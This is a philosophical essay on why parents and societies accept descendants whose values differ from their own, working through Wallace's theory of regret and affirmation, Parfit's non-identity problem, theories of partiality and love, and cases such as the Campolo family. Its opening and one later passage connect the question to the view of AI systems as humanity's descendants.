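# Why people accept descendants whose values differ from their own

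## What it means to accept descendants with different values

Children often grow up to hold values that their parents dislike, and later generations of a society often abandon values that earlier ones cherished. Yet few people conclude that they should not have had children or that later generations should not exist. Philosophers have offered several explanations, mostly in work on regret and family ties, and psychologists and sociologists have gathered evidence from families in which parents and children disagree. The question has become pressing because some writers now count AI systems among humanity's descendants. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), the economist Robin Hanson compares them with offspring whose strangeness is no reason to fight them. How much that comparison should reassure anyone depends on which features of human descendants lead people to accept them,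 and on whether AI systems would share those features.

Tony Campolo was an American evangelical preacher who had been a spiritual adviser to President Bill Clinton. His son Bart had also spent years in Christian ministry when he told his parents, after a Thanksgiving dinner, that he no longer believed in God. In Religion News Service's *Tony Campolo's surprise reaction when his son came out as a humanist*, Bart recalls his father saying he was sad, because "Christianity is my tribe, and I liked having you in my tribe". Tony could not recall his own words, but he called the conversation "upsetting" and "traumatic". He kept praying, and he told the reporter that the matter was not over. The two men stayed close, spoke regularly by phone and wrote a book together. According to Moral Apologetics' *Reflections on Why I Left, Why I Stayed*, Tony and his wife Peggy resolved to love their son just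 as he was, though Tony still wondered whether he could get Bart to reconsider.

Many families face some version of this. In *Will Our Children Cherish Our Faith?* (Institute for Family Studies), Loren Marks and David Dollahite quote a Pew Research Center estimate that 31% of people raised Christian leave religion between the ages of 15 and 29. Other parents have also stayed close to their children, as the Campolos did. For his doctoral thesis, *Parents' experiences of an adult child's religious deconversion* (2018), Glendon Wiebe interviewed evangelical parents and found many of them determined to keep both their faith and their child, some by giving certain biblical texts more weight than others. Their congregations often gave them little support in this. These interviews cannot show how common the response is, but they count against the stereotype of devout parents who shun a child for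 leaving the faith. A devout parent can grieve for years over a child's lost faith without ever wishing the child had not been born, and an account of acceptance needs to explain how the two go together.

### Five attitudes that share a name

Saying that a father like Tony Campolo "accepts" his son could mean any of five things. The father might love his son, or he might simply not regret that his son exists. He might approve of his son's new values. He might leave his son free to live by them, whether or not he approves. Or he might be willing to give his son power, such as control of the family's ministry. Parents who hold one of these attitudes often hold several, but they can hold some without the others.

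The writer Andrew Solomon interviewed more than 300 families for *Far from the Tree*, a book about children who differ profoundly from their parents. He told a meeting of psychiatrists in 2014 that most people love their children, "but acceptance may not happen in the cradle", PsychiatryOnline reported. His own parents always loved him but struggled to accept that he was gay. Solomon uses "acceptance" for the point at which parents stop seeing the difference as something to fix, which is closer to approval than to the absence of regret.

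Parents can also become less warm toward a child without regretting that they had the child. Vladimir Hedrih (2023), in *Abandoning religion often harms relationships with parents, study finds*, describes an analysis of survey data on 2,352 young Americans. Those who gave up their religion went on to report weaker relationships with their parents, mainly because the parents expressed love, praise and encouragement less often. This is a real harm from a difference in values. But a mother who praises her daughter less since the daughter left the church may not wish at all that the daughter had never lived, and measuring her warmth would not show whether she does.

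In *Replies*, an answer to critics of his book *The View from Here*, the philosopher R. Jay Wallace defines all-in regret as a settled preference that something in the past had been otherwise, so that one would change it if one could. A person can look back on something with pain without having this preference. Wallace borrows an example from Derek Parfit, in which a girl conceives a child when she is far too young to look after it. Wallace thinks that she ought not to have done so. Yet she comes to love the child, and she cannot wish the decision undone without wishing that the child had never existed. She can therefore believe that she decided wrongly and still have no all-in regret about it.

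Approval is a judgement on the values themselves, and a tolerant parent withholds it. Rainer Forst points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Toleration* that people can only tolerate what they object to. Without the objection, the right word is "indifference" or "affirmation". Tony Campolo's sadness and prayers were this kind of objection.

Another form of acceptance is leaving descendants free to choose their own values. Marks and Dollahite interviewed about 400 highly religious parents, who badly wanted their children to keep the faith. Most of them also said that the decision was ultimately the child's. Perhaps they said so only because nobody can make a grown child believe. Forst does not count enduring what one is powerless to stop as toleration, but he does count powerless people as tolerant if they would leave others alone even when they had the power to interfere. A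 parent who is tolerant in this sense may still refuse to hand over power, as when a preacher respects his son's right to be a humanist but declines to give him the pulpit.

From here on, "acceptance" means not regretting that one's descendants exist and not wishing them replaced by others. People can accept their descendants without approving of their values, and while wanting them to change. A father who hopes his son will reconsider his beliefs still wants the same son, but a father who would swap his son for the believer next door does not accept him. Acceptance requires less than what Wallace calls affirmation, the contrary of all-in regret, which is a settled preference that the past should not have been otherwise. A parent who feels pulled both ways and has never settled the matter does not affirm the past, but has no all-in regret either.

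### Lineal and collective descendants

A person's lineal descendants are their children, grandchildren and later offspring. Collective descendants are the later generations of a society, or of humanity, whoever their parents are. A childless person has only collective descendants. People easily switch between the two meanings, as in the phrase "our children's children", and so can miss that a conclusion about one kind of descendant may not apply to the other.

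On Wallace's account, the young mother cannot regret her decision because she looks back on it as someone who loves a particular child. Before she conceived, there was no child to love, and nothing in the account gave her a reason to go ahead. People thinking today about the inhabitants of the twenty-third century are in the position she was in then. They know none of these future people, and many of the decisions that will determine who they are remain open. If attachment were the whole explanation of acceptance, it would explain why a man accepts his daughter but not why he accepts people in the twenty-third century. Attachment might extend through the generations, since people love their grandchildren, who will love theirs, but it is far from obvious that this leads anyone to love descendants they will never meet.

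Wanting distant descendants to change is also harder to distinguish from wanting different descendants. Bart Campolo could return to the church and still be Bart. But a change large enough to make a distant generation devout would alter who met whom and when they had children, so different people would be born. Wishing now for the twenty-third century to be devout is, in practice, wishing for a different population. A parent can therefore accept a child while hoping the child will become devout, but holding the same hope for a remote generation comes close to withdrawing acceptance from it.

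A generation also has less control than a parent over whether its descendants gain power. Parents can keep a child out of the family firm, but a generation cannot exclude its successors for long, because it dies and its laws, land and weapons pass to whoever is left. Accepting later generations is still a different attitude from being willing to hand them power, but anyone who wants those generations to exist has to put up with their gaining it.

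### Kinds of value difference

Some differences in values are harder to accept than others. Many parents have preferences about tastes and ways of life, such as what their children eat, whether they marry, and what work they do, but don't really object when their children choose differently. Differences over religion and politics go deeper because each side thinks the other is mistaken about something important. Even people who tolerate all these differences may still require their descendants to meet a moral minimum of basic decency, such as not murdering.

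Forst's analysis of toleration is similar. He sorts beliefs and practices into those a person agrees with, those the person finds wrong but tolerable, and those the person finds intolerable. For parents in liberal societies, religious and political differences usually fall in the second group, although the boundaries vary from parent to parent. To someone who believes that unbelievers go to hell, a son's loss of faith is more serious than a difference of opinion. Tony Campolo believed in hell, but he declined to speculate about whether his son Bart was going there.

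On NPR's *TED Radio Hour*, Solomon distinguished "vertical" identities, which parents pass to children, from "horizontal" ones, which people learn from their peers. Ethnicity and language are vertical, and religion often is too. Deafness is usually horizontal, since most deaf children have hearing parents. A child who drops the family's religion ends something that was meant to be passed down, which may be why Tony spoke of losing a member of his tribe. Many of Solomon's families were coming to terms with deafness, dwarfism or Down syndrome, none of which is a difference in values. Their experience shows that parents can love children who are very unlike them, but it is weaker evidence about how parents respond to a child whose convictions they think are wrong.

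The moral minimum marks a limit of toleration, but it need not be a limit of acceptance. Forst's limit concerns which beliefs and practices to reject. A mother can find her son's conduct intolerable, report him to the police, and still not wish that he had never existed. The hardest case on record may be that of Sue Klebold, whose son Dylan was one of the two killers at Columbine High School in 1999. In Chapter 16's *The Joy of Difficult Love*, an interview with Solomon, the interviewer quotes her as saying that the world would have been better had Dylan never been born, but that "it would not have been better for me". She seems to be describing an agent-relative reason, one that one person has and others lack. Whether she accepts her son in the strict sense is harder to say. All-in regret depends on whether she would undo his birth if she could, and her two judgements conflict without settling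 that. Still, one mother's testimony is enough to show that even mass murder need not turn a parent's attitude into plain regret. But nobody else has her reason, and if a whole future generation took to murder, it is hard to see who could say what she said.

### What might ground acceptance

A ground is a feature that explains or justifies acceptance. There are six main candidates:

- Attachment to particular people is the bond that grows from knowing and caring for someone, and that makes the thought of a world without them unwelcome.
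- Parental partiality is the special concern that parents have for a child because the child is theirs, and it can come before any bond, as when a man learns that he has a grown daughter.
- Genetic kinship is descent by blood, with the shared genes that come with it.
- Shared human nature consists of the capacities and feelings that humans have in common whatever their culture, so that even very strange descendants would still grieve and make friends.
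- Cultural continuity is the handing on of practices, arguments and institutions, so that later forms grow out of earlier ones.
- Similarity of values might do the work after all, if descendants agree with their forebears about far more than the quarrels suggest.

Benjamin Lange, in *The Ethics of Partiality*, sorts defenders of partiality by whether they locate its source in a person's own projects, in the relationship, or in the other person's value as an individual. The choice matters for descendants because a relationship needs two parties with some tie to each other, while any future person could have value as an individual.

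What explains people's acceptance of descendants with different values is a separate question from what justifies it. Maria Alvarez and Jonathan Way, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), distinguish the reasons that favour an action from the reasons for which someone acts, and both from facts that merely explain the action. In their example, a finance minister has a reason to tax sugary drinks because the tax will reduce child obesity. A corrupt minister might introduce the tax because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company, which explains her action but doesn't justify it. The same distinctions apply to attitudes such as acceptance. Evolution may have shaped parents to cling to their offspring, which would explain their acceptance without giving anyone a reason for it. The parent thinks only "she is my daughter", and whether that is a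 good reason is a further question.

It matters whether kinship justifies accepting descendants or only explains why people do. If it only explains acceptance, people might fail to warm to descendants without it, but they would have just as much reason to accept them and could try to overcome their coldness as they would a prejudice. If kinship justifies acceptance, the coldness would be appropriate. Parents' own sense of why they care is some evidence about which view is right, but philosophers disagree about how strong it is. Lange quotes Simon Keller, who thinks it would be depressing if people systematically misperceived their reasons in the cases where they care most. Opponents deny that what moves parents to care must also justify their caring, and Lange judges the wider debate to be at an impasse.

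### Removing one ground at a time

One way to test whether a ground for acceptance matters is to find a case where only that ground is missing and see whether people still accept their descendants. Adopted children have no genetic kinship with their parents, but nearly every other ground remains. When a child abandons the parents' religion, much of the similarity in values is lost. Where no real family provides a suitable case, we have to use thought experiments.

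Philosophers have long argued by comparing pairs of cases that differ in a single respect, a method they know has a weakness. *The Significance of Value Additivity* recounts the best-known pair, from James Rachels. One man drowns his innocent cousin. Another sets out to do the same, finds his cousin already drowning, and stands by. Neither man seems worse than the other, so Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die doesn't in itself matter morally in euthanasia either. Shelly Kagan objected that such arguments covertly assume that value is additive, meaning that each factor contributes the same amount in every case. A factor might instead matter a great deal in one case and not at all in another.

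In families, a ground for acceptance may matter even if acceptance survives without it, because another ground may be enough. Suppose that attachment and kinship can each sustain acceptance alone. Acceptance then survives in adoption, where kinship is missing, and may also survive when a father has never met his son and so has no attachment to him. But it might collapse if both grounds were missing. These cases therefore show only that a ground is unnecessary while the others are in place. It also helps to look for cases in which one ground is present almost alone, such as a sperm donor's tie to offspring he has never met.

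Imagined cases are also risky because people predict their own acceptance badly. Karen Robards, whose son has Down syndrome, told Solomon that she would cure him in an instant for his sake, but that for her own she would not give up the experience for anything. She said that when he was born, 23 years earlier, she would never have believed she could come to feel this way. Wallace's account predicts such reversals, because the attachment that changes a parent's view forms only once the child exists. A person who recoils from an imagined descendant may therefore be reporting only how things look before any attachment has formed.

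## Why parents rarely regret the children they have

Philosophers writing about regret have studied attachment more closely than any other ground for acceptance, and most recent discussion concerns Wallace's theory. Wallace (2016) argues in *Précis of The View from Here* that, because of love, people often need not regret a decision that was wrong. This conflicts with the common assumption that whoever makes a wrong decision should regret it.

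### From loving a child to affirming the past

The theory starts from the difference between loving a person and admiring something. A visitor can admire Venice and remain deeply ambivalent about the social conditions that produced it. Wallace maintains in *Replies to Symposiasts on The View from Here* (2016) that love is different because the lover is invested in the person and does not merely appreciate their good qualities.

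Someone who is invested in this way affirms the other person's existence unconditionally. Much everyday affirmation is conditional, because it takes the circumstances as given. I can admire the firefighters who rescued a family and still wish there had been no fire. But in Wallace's view, a mother who is glad that her daughter exists prefers, all things considered, that her daughter should have come to exist.

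Affirming a loved person's existence in this way leads people to affirm whatever was necessary for that person to exist, which Wallace calls the "affirmation dynamic". The philosopher Niko Kolodny explains it by the familiar rule that anyone who intends an end must also intend the means it requires. Wallace thinks that affirming something in the past resembles an intention, because it settles what one would do if one could choose again. A mother who would choose for her daughter to exist would therefore also have to choose to conceive her.

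In Parfit's example, a 14-year-old girl decides to have a child. Her decision is wrong because waiting would be better for her and because she cannot give a child the care it is entitled to. Years later she asks herself whether she would rather have waited. Wallace holds that she must answer by considering what would actually have happened. If she had waited, her child would never have existed. Because she loves the child, she cannot prefer to have waited.

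Wallace thinks the wrong the mother did does not leave her torn. Thomas Nagel, reviewing Wallace's book in the London Review of Books, explains that the person with a claim to better care was the child, who also prefers her life to never having lived, so nobody still has a complaint. Wallace contrasts the mother with a character of Bernard Williams's, loosely based on the painter Gauguin, who abandons his family and finds success in Tahiti. The painter cannot simply wish he had stayed at home, but his family still has a grievance, and Wallace thinks he should be deeply ambivalent.

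This contrast matters for parents whose children have bad values. If a son's beliefs merely disappoint his father, the father's position is much like the young mother's. But if the son acts on his values and injures people, the victims have a complaint that parental love cannot remove, and the father's position is closer to the painter's. Sue Klebold's divided judgement about her son's birth fits this pattern.

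### The child there would have been instead

The young mother's predicament depends on a point Parfit made famous as the non-identity problem. Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm, so conceiving at a different time would almost always have produced someone else. Wallace estimates that a delay of more than a few weeks would have been enough. As Lenman's *La Révolution est un bloc?* (2016) describes the problem, the young mother seems to do something wrong even though her child is no worse off than if he had never existed. The point about timing also affects what parents can coherently wish for, since a mother who thinks her son would have turned out kinder if she had waited is comparing him with a different person.

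The idea is much older than Parfit. *Existence, Self-Interest, and the Problem of Evil* (Adams, 1979) quotes Leibniz on people who resent Adam and Eve for their sin. Leibniz compares them to someone who resents being only half noble because his father chose a humbler bride, forgetting that a different marriage would have produced a different child. *Love and the Problem of Evil* (Adams, 2006) gives an example from Adams's own family. His grandfather, an army chaplain, survived a mustard gas attack in the First World War, but his damaged lungs eventually made it hard for him to preach. He took an editing job in Philadelphia and moved his family there, where Adams's mother later met Adams's father. Without the war, Adams would almost certainly not exist.

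The non-identity point applies to wishing that one had waited or married someone else, but not to most wishes about a child's values, because values depend heavily on what happens after conception. If Bart Campolo had kept his faith, he would still have been the same person, born to the same parents on the same day. If love keeps parents from wishing that their child had different values, it must be for some other reason.

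Adams considers the life of Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing at 19 months and became a celebrated public figure. He doubts that it would have been reasonable for her, as an adult, to wish that she had kept them, even if she would have been happier. She would still have been Helen Keller, but hardly a day of her life would have resembled the life that the actual Keller cared about. Adams argues that we prize projects, friendships and a personal history in ourselves and in those we love, not only "bare metaphysical identity".

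Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, applies a similar thought to the parents of a deaf adult whose deafness has shaped his character and friendships. Suppose they could have had him cured as a baby, and his life would then have gone better in every way they should care about. Harman argues that they can still reasonably be glad they did not, because they love the man he became. She means that their preference is reasonable in itself, not just that it makes them feel better. If she is right, attachment can justify acceptance as well as explain it.

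She does not claim that love always takes this form. A parent can love a child and still wish the child were more sensitive to other people's feelings. But the more that would have to change along with a child's values, the less room love leaves for wishing those values were different. Adams points out that the earlier an imagined life branches off from the real one, the less the two usually have in common. If Bart Campolo had never lost his faith, decades of his life would have been the same, so his father can wish for that without wishing away much of the son he knows. A father who wishes his irreverent, argumentative daughter had been raised from infancy in a strict sect is wishing for someone he might barely recognise.

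### How much of history a parent must affirm

Karen Jones notes in *Regret and Affirmation* that the affirmation dynamic, traced far enough back, would commit her to affirming the Irish potato famine and colonial wars against the Maori, because the people she loves would not exist without them. Wallace accepts conclusions of this sort and calls the result a modest form of nihilism, since it leaves people committed to affirming things that do not deserve it. His critics have disputed several steps in the argument.

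Nagel proposes a "statute of limitations" in his London Review of Books piece, under which people can take most of the world they inherited as given and keep their regrets and affirmations for what came afterwards. Wallace replies that any cutoff would be arbitrary. He seems to be right about this, at least if affirmation works like intention. If an end requires certain means, it doesn't matter whether they lie ten years back or four hundred.

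James Lenman thinks Wallace links our attitude to good things too closely to our attitude to their causes. He imagines a man who storms out of his house to confront someone for selling drugs to his son. Moments later a gas leak blows up the house. Lenman argues that the man can be glad to be alive and still deplore the drug dealing, because something else might have got him out of the house. Likewise, the young mother can affirm her son and wish that doctors had frozen the embryo until she was ready. Wallace agrees that she can wish this, but he thinks she must still ask whether she would rather have waited, given that no such technique was available. Because she loves her son, she would not.

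Love gives a parent reason to take joy in a child's existence, but Jones sees no reason why it should also govern the parent's verdict on the history that led to the child. A parent judging the past can weigh reasons that everyone shares alongside reasons that come from love, or can decline to reach an overall verdict. Wallace answers by asking whether we should want parents who are deeply ambivalent about having brought their children into the world. This reply has some force when applied to the decision to conceive, since a child might well be hurt to learn of such ambivalence. It has much less force when applied to the famine, since few children would feel less loved because their mother wished that a million people had not starved.

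Oded Na'aman disputes the comparison between affirmation and intention. In *Can We Intend the Past?*, Na'aman (2017) argues that nobody can intend what they believe to be impossible, and nobody believes they can change the past. Making the intention conditional does not help, because a man who intends to run naked through the streets if two and two make five has not committed himself to doing anything. If affirmation is not like intention, the rule about ends and means does not apply to it, and parents who affirm their child's existence need not also affirm the past events it depended on. Wallace, responding to a related worry from the philosopher Jules Holroyd, says that affirmation resembles intention in its nature and content, since it settles a question about what one would do, and not in any effect on future action. That seems a fair description of some people's attitudes, but it is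 much less clear whether the resemblance is enough to make the rule about ends and means apply.

Acceptance does not depend on how this dispute is resolved. The dispute is about how much a loving parent must affirm besides the child, and none of these critics thinks that the young mother should regret her child's existence. If Jones is right, she may never make up her mind about the decision to conceive, but that is different from all-in regret. If Na'aman is right, she may even be able to wish she had decided differently without having to prefer a world without her child.

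### Parents who do regret it

Wallace reasons that a mother affirms her son because she loves him. His reasoning does not mention the child's values, and she need not love her son for his opinions. The theory's main attraction as an explanation of acceptance is that it shows how a parent can think a child badly mistaken about religion or politics and feel no regret at all. A child's values could still matter indirectly if they prevented or eroded the parent's love. Lenman mentions Birdie Hubbard, a character in Lillian Hellman's play *The Little Foxes*, who confesses that she does not like her own son. He still considers it fairly safe to assume that a mother will love even a child whom others find hard to love.

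The evidence offered for that bet is thin. Wallace calls his claim about the role of attachment "quasi-empirical", and supports it partly by observing that nearly everyone who writes about the young mother takes her lack of regret for granted. Agreement among philosophers is weak evidence of what mothers feel. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews was also surprised that Wallace defends the affirmation dynamic so little in his book, given how much depends on it.

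Some parents say they regret having children. Whether they are counterexamples depends on what they have in mind. A father who answers "no" when a pollster asks if he would have children again may be thinking of the lost sleep and the career he gave up, without imagining a world without his two daughters. Na'aman points out that people often wish the past had been different without imagining a specific alternative. Someone who gets food poisoning from a burger, for example, may wish they had not eaten it without having another meal in mind.

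The strongest challenge to Wallace's theory would be a parent who loves a particular child, understands that undoing the decision would mean that the child never existed, and would undo it anyway. A poll that only asks people whether they would have children again cannot identify such parents. It also cannot show whether a child's values affected the answer, since exhaustion, money problems or a bad marriage could also lead a parent to say no. To learn whether values matter, researchers would have to ask parents about a particular child, and ask separately whether they still love that child. The theory would fit well with regret found only among parents who had stopped loving the child, but not with regret over the politics of a child they still loved dearly.

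### Looking back and choosing in advance

Suppose the girl of 14 has not yet conceived, and she has read Wallace. She might reason that if she has a child now, she will be glad she did, and so she should. Harman calls this "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning and notes that people use it all the time. When Harman was deciding between working on a paper and going to a film, realising that she would be glad the next day if she worked helped her see that she should. The girl's argument has the same form, but it is plainly bad.

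Harman rejects a tempting principle behind both arguments, which is roughly that if you can reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, when you will be no worse placed to judge, you should have it now. A principle like this may hold for beliefs, because beliefs aim at the truth and the truth about a given matter stays the same. But Harman argues that what it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom one loves, and that changes. The mother's later preference is reasonable because she loves her child. The girl does not yet love any such child, so she has no comparable reason to prefer conceiving now.

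The girl could also predict that she will be glad if she waits. She will then have a different child in her twenties, whom Harman calls Tommy, and be thankful that she did not become a mother at 14. Harman also denies that this makes both choices reasonable, because waiting is clearly better and the girl can see that it is. Asking which choice would make her gladder doesn't help either. Harman imagines a woman who is barely coping with four children and knows that a fifth would leave the whole family considerably worse off. She should stop at four, even though she would then feel only mild satisfaction at having been sensible, whereas if she had the fifth she would love it and find the thought of its not existing unbearable.

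Lenman makes the same point about marriage. He imagines a people who marry strangers and nearly always come to love them. A man wondering whether to marry Bertha knows he would probably come to love her, but he would probably come to love anyone else he married, so this gives him no reason to choose her. Once they are married, his love for her gives him a strong reason to be glad he chose her.

Expected gladness is still useful evidence for a choice when it comes from the merits of the choice. Harman will be glad she worked on her paper because working was the better option. When the gladness would come from love for someone who exists only because of the choice, it is weak evidence that the choice was good. Adams suggests that God, who knows the future, might rightly love in advance what human beings can love only in retrospect.

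The same difference appears when a society makes choices that affect who will exist. Parfit imagined a generation that adopts a risky nuclear energy policy. Three centuries later an accident releases radiation, and its victims learn that they will die at about 40. After so much time, none of them would have existed without the policy, and Parfit thought that they would not regret it if their lives were worth living. Adams is less sure, and agrees with the philosopher James Woodward that people can reasonably regret some of the things their own existence depended on. But even if the victims were wholeheartedly glad of the policy, that would not have given the earlier generation a reason to adopt it. Adams concludes that the main reason not to use up the world's fuel is the kind of society that would result, since people in that society could rarely say that they personally would have been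 better off if the fuel had been conserved.

Parents can be glad their child exists without approving of the child's values, because they already love the child. People choosing which descendants to create, whether human or artificial, do not yet love any of the candidates. Whichever ones they choose will probably be glad to exist and will have people who love them, so they have to compare the candidates on other grounds. They have good reason to start with what the candidates would value and how they would treat others.

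## Why parents love children whatever their values

Wallace's theory assumes that a mother loves her child. It does not explain why she loves him, or whether she would still have reason to if he came to value things she despises. Philosophers have mostly approached these questions through partiality, asking what entitles a mother to favor her own child over others who are just as deserving. If her reasons depend on the child's values, they should weaken when those values change. Most of the leading theories imply that her reasons need not weaken, but they differ on what she still owes him.

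### Weighing one child against another

Suppose a mother deciding whom to help counts each unit of a stranger's welfare once and each unit of her own child's welfare *w* times, where *w* is greater than 1. She picks the option with the highest total. If her *w* is 3, she will give two units to her child rather than five to a stranger, because six is more than five. If her *w* is 2, she will help the stranger. Her reason for favouring her child is agent-relative because her neighbour gives the extra weight to a different child. Lange separates the claim that people may favour those close to them from the claim that they must, and thinks common sense accepts both.

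Now suppose the mother has two grown children, Anna and Ben. She raised them with equal care and has been equally close to both, but Anna shares most of her values and Ben shares few. If the relationship determines the weight, each child should get the same weight, say 3. If similarity of values determines it, the weight should rise with agreement, say *w* = 1 + 2*s*, where *s* is the share of important moral and religious questions on which a person agrees with the mother. On a mixed theory, being her child might be worth 2, with *s* added, so *w* = 2 + *s*. The numbers are invented to show how the theories' predictions differ.

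| Theory | Anna (agrees on 90%) | Ben (agrees on 20%) | Stranger (agrees on 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Value similarity | 2.8 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Mixed | 2.9 | 2.2 | 1 |

If the mother's savings would bring Anna four units of welfare or Ben five, under the relationship theory she should help Ben, by 15 to 12. The similarity theory favours Anna, by 11.2 to 7, and the mixed theory favours her narrowly, by 11.6 to 11. The similarity theory looks much worse when the choice is between five units for Ben and three for a stranger who shares the mother's views. It implies that she should help the stranger, by 8.4 to 7, but few parents would do this or think they ought to.

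The mixed theory is harder to dismiss, because some parents in the American survey data become less warm toward children who leave their religion, roughly as it predicts. But praise and affection are different from help, and how parents behave doesn't establish what they have reason to do.

The weight parents give their child's interests matters even when it doesn't change what the child receives. In *Parental Partiality and Future Children*, Thomas Douglas (2019) imagines a mother, Edith, who thinks parental partiality is unjustified and tries to treat all equally needy children alike. She rarely meets other children, and those she meets are usually less needy than her own, so her child gets as much of her time and money as most children get from their parents. Her neighbour Femke gives her own child the same amount, but does so because she puts that child first. Douglas thinks something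 is wrong with Edith's parenting, and concludes that parents have reason to give their children special consideration as well as benefits. If Ben's mother kept helping him after he changed his politics, but only because nobody needier had come along, he would have lost something even though he received just as much.

### Projects, relationships and individuals

Bioethics Today's *Is partiality justified?* recounts an example from Keller that separates the three main justifications of partiality. Two houses are on fire, with your parents in one and two strangers in the other, and you have time to save only one pair. If asked why you chose your parents, you might say "They are *my* parents", which appeals to your own life and projects. You might instead say "They are my *parents*", which appeals to the relationship, or "They are Mike and Jean", which appeals to the individuals themselves.

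Williams is the best-known source of the projects view. He suggested that some projects are so central to a person that they help make up who that person is and give their life meaning. For many people, raising a child is such a project. Whether it survives a change in the child's values depends on what the project was. If a father's project was to raise a devout Christian, he has failed if his son stops believing, but he can continue if it was to raise this particular boy and see him through life. The view also has trouble explaining why parents must continue. Lange points out that someone whose project is playing the drums does nothing wrong by giving it up. Defenders reply that joint projects can create duties. That may explain duties in marriages and friendships, but a baby has not joined a project with its parents.

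Samuel Scheffler and Kolodny defend versions of the relationships view. For Scheffler, being partial to someone is part of having a relationship that is worth valuing for its own sake. Political disagreement rarely makes a parent-child relationship worthless, so a parent's reasons for partiality usually survive it, although years of cruelty might end them. Keller objects that a mother rushing to the hospital is thinking about her daughter, not their relationship. Kolodny replies that valuing a relationship can consist largely of focusing on the other person.

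Keller holds the individuals view. He thinks that the daughter's own value gives her mother reason to help her, and that the relationship merely enables this value to give her mother reasons that other people lack. Since the daughter would be just as valuable if she disagreed with her mother about everything, her mother's reasons remain when her values change. Critics object that other children are valuable too, so the view would also give parents reason to help them, and that it seems to justify favouring one's own child only by denying that strangers have a claim. Keller replies in part that a parent's special care is itself good for a child, and that a stranger could not supply it. That seems right about young children, but it is less obvious that a self-sufficient son of 45 needs much that only his mother can give.

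### Why a shared past might matter

Kolodny tries to explain why friends and siblings have special reasons to help each other while people with the same blood type do not. According to the philosopher Nina Brewer-Davis, his answer is that a relationship such as friendship consists of many separate encounters. One kindness gives you reason to be grateful, and many kindnesses from the same person over many years give you reason for something similar to gratitude but more lasting. Kolodny calls this correspondence "resonance".

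He illustrates it with two travellers who receive the same help. One gets it from a series of strangers, repays each one and moves on. The other gets all of it from a single companion and ends up with an open-ended reason to care about that companion.

Shared history cannot fully explain parents' love, because parents have hardly any history with a newborn. Kolodny adds that a society is collectively responsible for its children and that parents share in this responsibility. Brewer-Davis finds this a strange basis for parental care, since a mother might fulfil her share better by abandoning her own child and looking after another. Shared history is supposed to explain why she should care for her own child instead.

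Biological ties matter little in an explanation based on history. Brewer-Davis thinks biological parents who take no part in raising a child have no reason to expect partiality later, while adoptive parents do. Douglas allows that a genetic tie might give parents some reason to favour a child they did not raise, but finds it implausible that this reason is as strong as the one that comes from raising a child.

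A change in Ben's values doesn't change his past with his mother. She nursed him through measles when he was six, whatever he now thinks about abortion, and on Kolodny's account those years still give her reason to love him. But their history also includes what happens from now on, so if Ben spends the next decade sneering at her over dinner, that will affect her reasons too.

Brewer-Davis objects that Kolodny never explains why encounters matter or why it matters that they are all with one person. Two friends may have coffee every week for years without any single meeting seeming significant. She proposes that encounters matter because people who spend time together shape each other's beliefs, desires and values. A lasting companion does this more coherently than a series of strangers, just as a story by one author is more coherent than one to which everyone in a room adds a sentence. Parents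 shape a child more than almost anyone else does, and the child also shapes them.

This proposal is attractive partly because influence does not require agreement. Brewer-Davis notes that people rarely adopt each other's ideas wholesale. A woman who became a socialist during 20 years of arguments with her conservative father may owe much of her thinking to him. But influence can also be harmful, and a bully may profoundly shape a victim who has no reason to love him. Brewer-Davis suggests that such relationships may give people special reasons for anger or avoidance, but she leaves open how to tell which response a particular history calls for. Her proposal explains why a parent has a special relationship with a child better than it explains why the parent should love the child.

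Another approach is to ask what parents and children gain from each other. In *Legitimate Parental Partiality*, Brighouse and Swift argue that children gain a loving bond with a particular adult, a sense of continuity with the past, and the security of having someone with a special duty to care for them. Parents gain an intimate relationship with a child whose interests they are responsible for protecting. Those interests usually include becoming an adult who can take over responsibility for her own judgement.

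Brighouse and Swift's favourite example is the bedtime story. A father who reads to his daughter gives her his full attention and calms her before sleep. The story also gives them something to talk about later and helps them identify more closely with each other. Brighouse and Swift think parents must be free to do this, and to take their children to church or Hebrew school, even though these activities give some children an advantage over others. They do not think the same of expensive private schooling, because parents and children can normally be close without it.

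They also think that parents' freedom to involve children in their own way of life shrinks as the children develop interests of their own. On this account, a daughter who thinks for herself and leaves the church has done something her parents were supposed to make possible. Her parents still lose the closeness that came from worshipping together, but that loss does not show that they failed as parents or that the relationship is over.

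### What love responds to

Some dutiful parents presumably favour a child for good reason without loving the child. Philosophers disagree about whether love itself needs a reason. Frankfurt (2009), in *The Reasons of Love*, argues that parents' love makes their children valuable to them, and that this love does not come from noticing how valuable the children are. He loved his own children before they were born, when he knew almost nothing about them, and he does not think they are better than the many other children he loves less.

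Frankfurt uses "love" to mean a disinterested concern for what is good for someone. People can love someone they don't like, and they can't simply decide to start or stop. If parents love this way, their love did not come from the child's good values, and it still has its basis if the child loses those values. Frankfurt says that if his children turned out "ferociously wicked", he might come to see his love for them as regrettable, but he suspects he would go on loving them.

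Frankfurt's account does more to explain why parents' love lasts than to justify it. He attributes parents' general tendency to love their children to natural selection, and he accepts that people can love something they know to be utterly bad, which he calls a misfortune. He offers little guidance to a mother who wonders whether she ought to go on loving a cruel son, since he thinks it is a mistake to ask whether his children are worthy of his love.

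Velleman (1999), in *Love as a Moral Emotion*, holds that love responds to a value that every person has. He identifies it with what Kant called rational nature, which he explains as the capacity to care about things reflectively. Kant held that a person has dignity rather than a price, and so cannot be replaced by an equivalent. In Velleman's view, loving someone means being so struck by this value that one drops one's emotional defences against them. People love only a few others because they can see the value clearly in only a few. A man's wife, for example, may see it in his walk or his jokes when nobody else does.

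Velleman's theory gives parents a reason to love a child who rejects everything they believe, since the atheist child of religious parents cares about things just as reflectively as they do. But a child's values might affect whether a parent can see this. A father who hears only slogans from his son may find it hard to see that his son cares about things reflectively, even though he does.

In *A Temporal Relationship Theory for the Justification of Love*, Wong argues that a good theory must explain both why people love for particular reasons and why love can outlast those reasons. Wong thinks that neither theories based on a person's qualities nor theories based on the person can explain both. Parental love may be easier to explain than romantic love, because most parents do not select a child for particular reasons and love whichever child they have.

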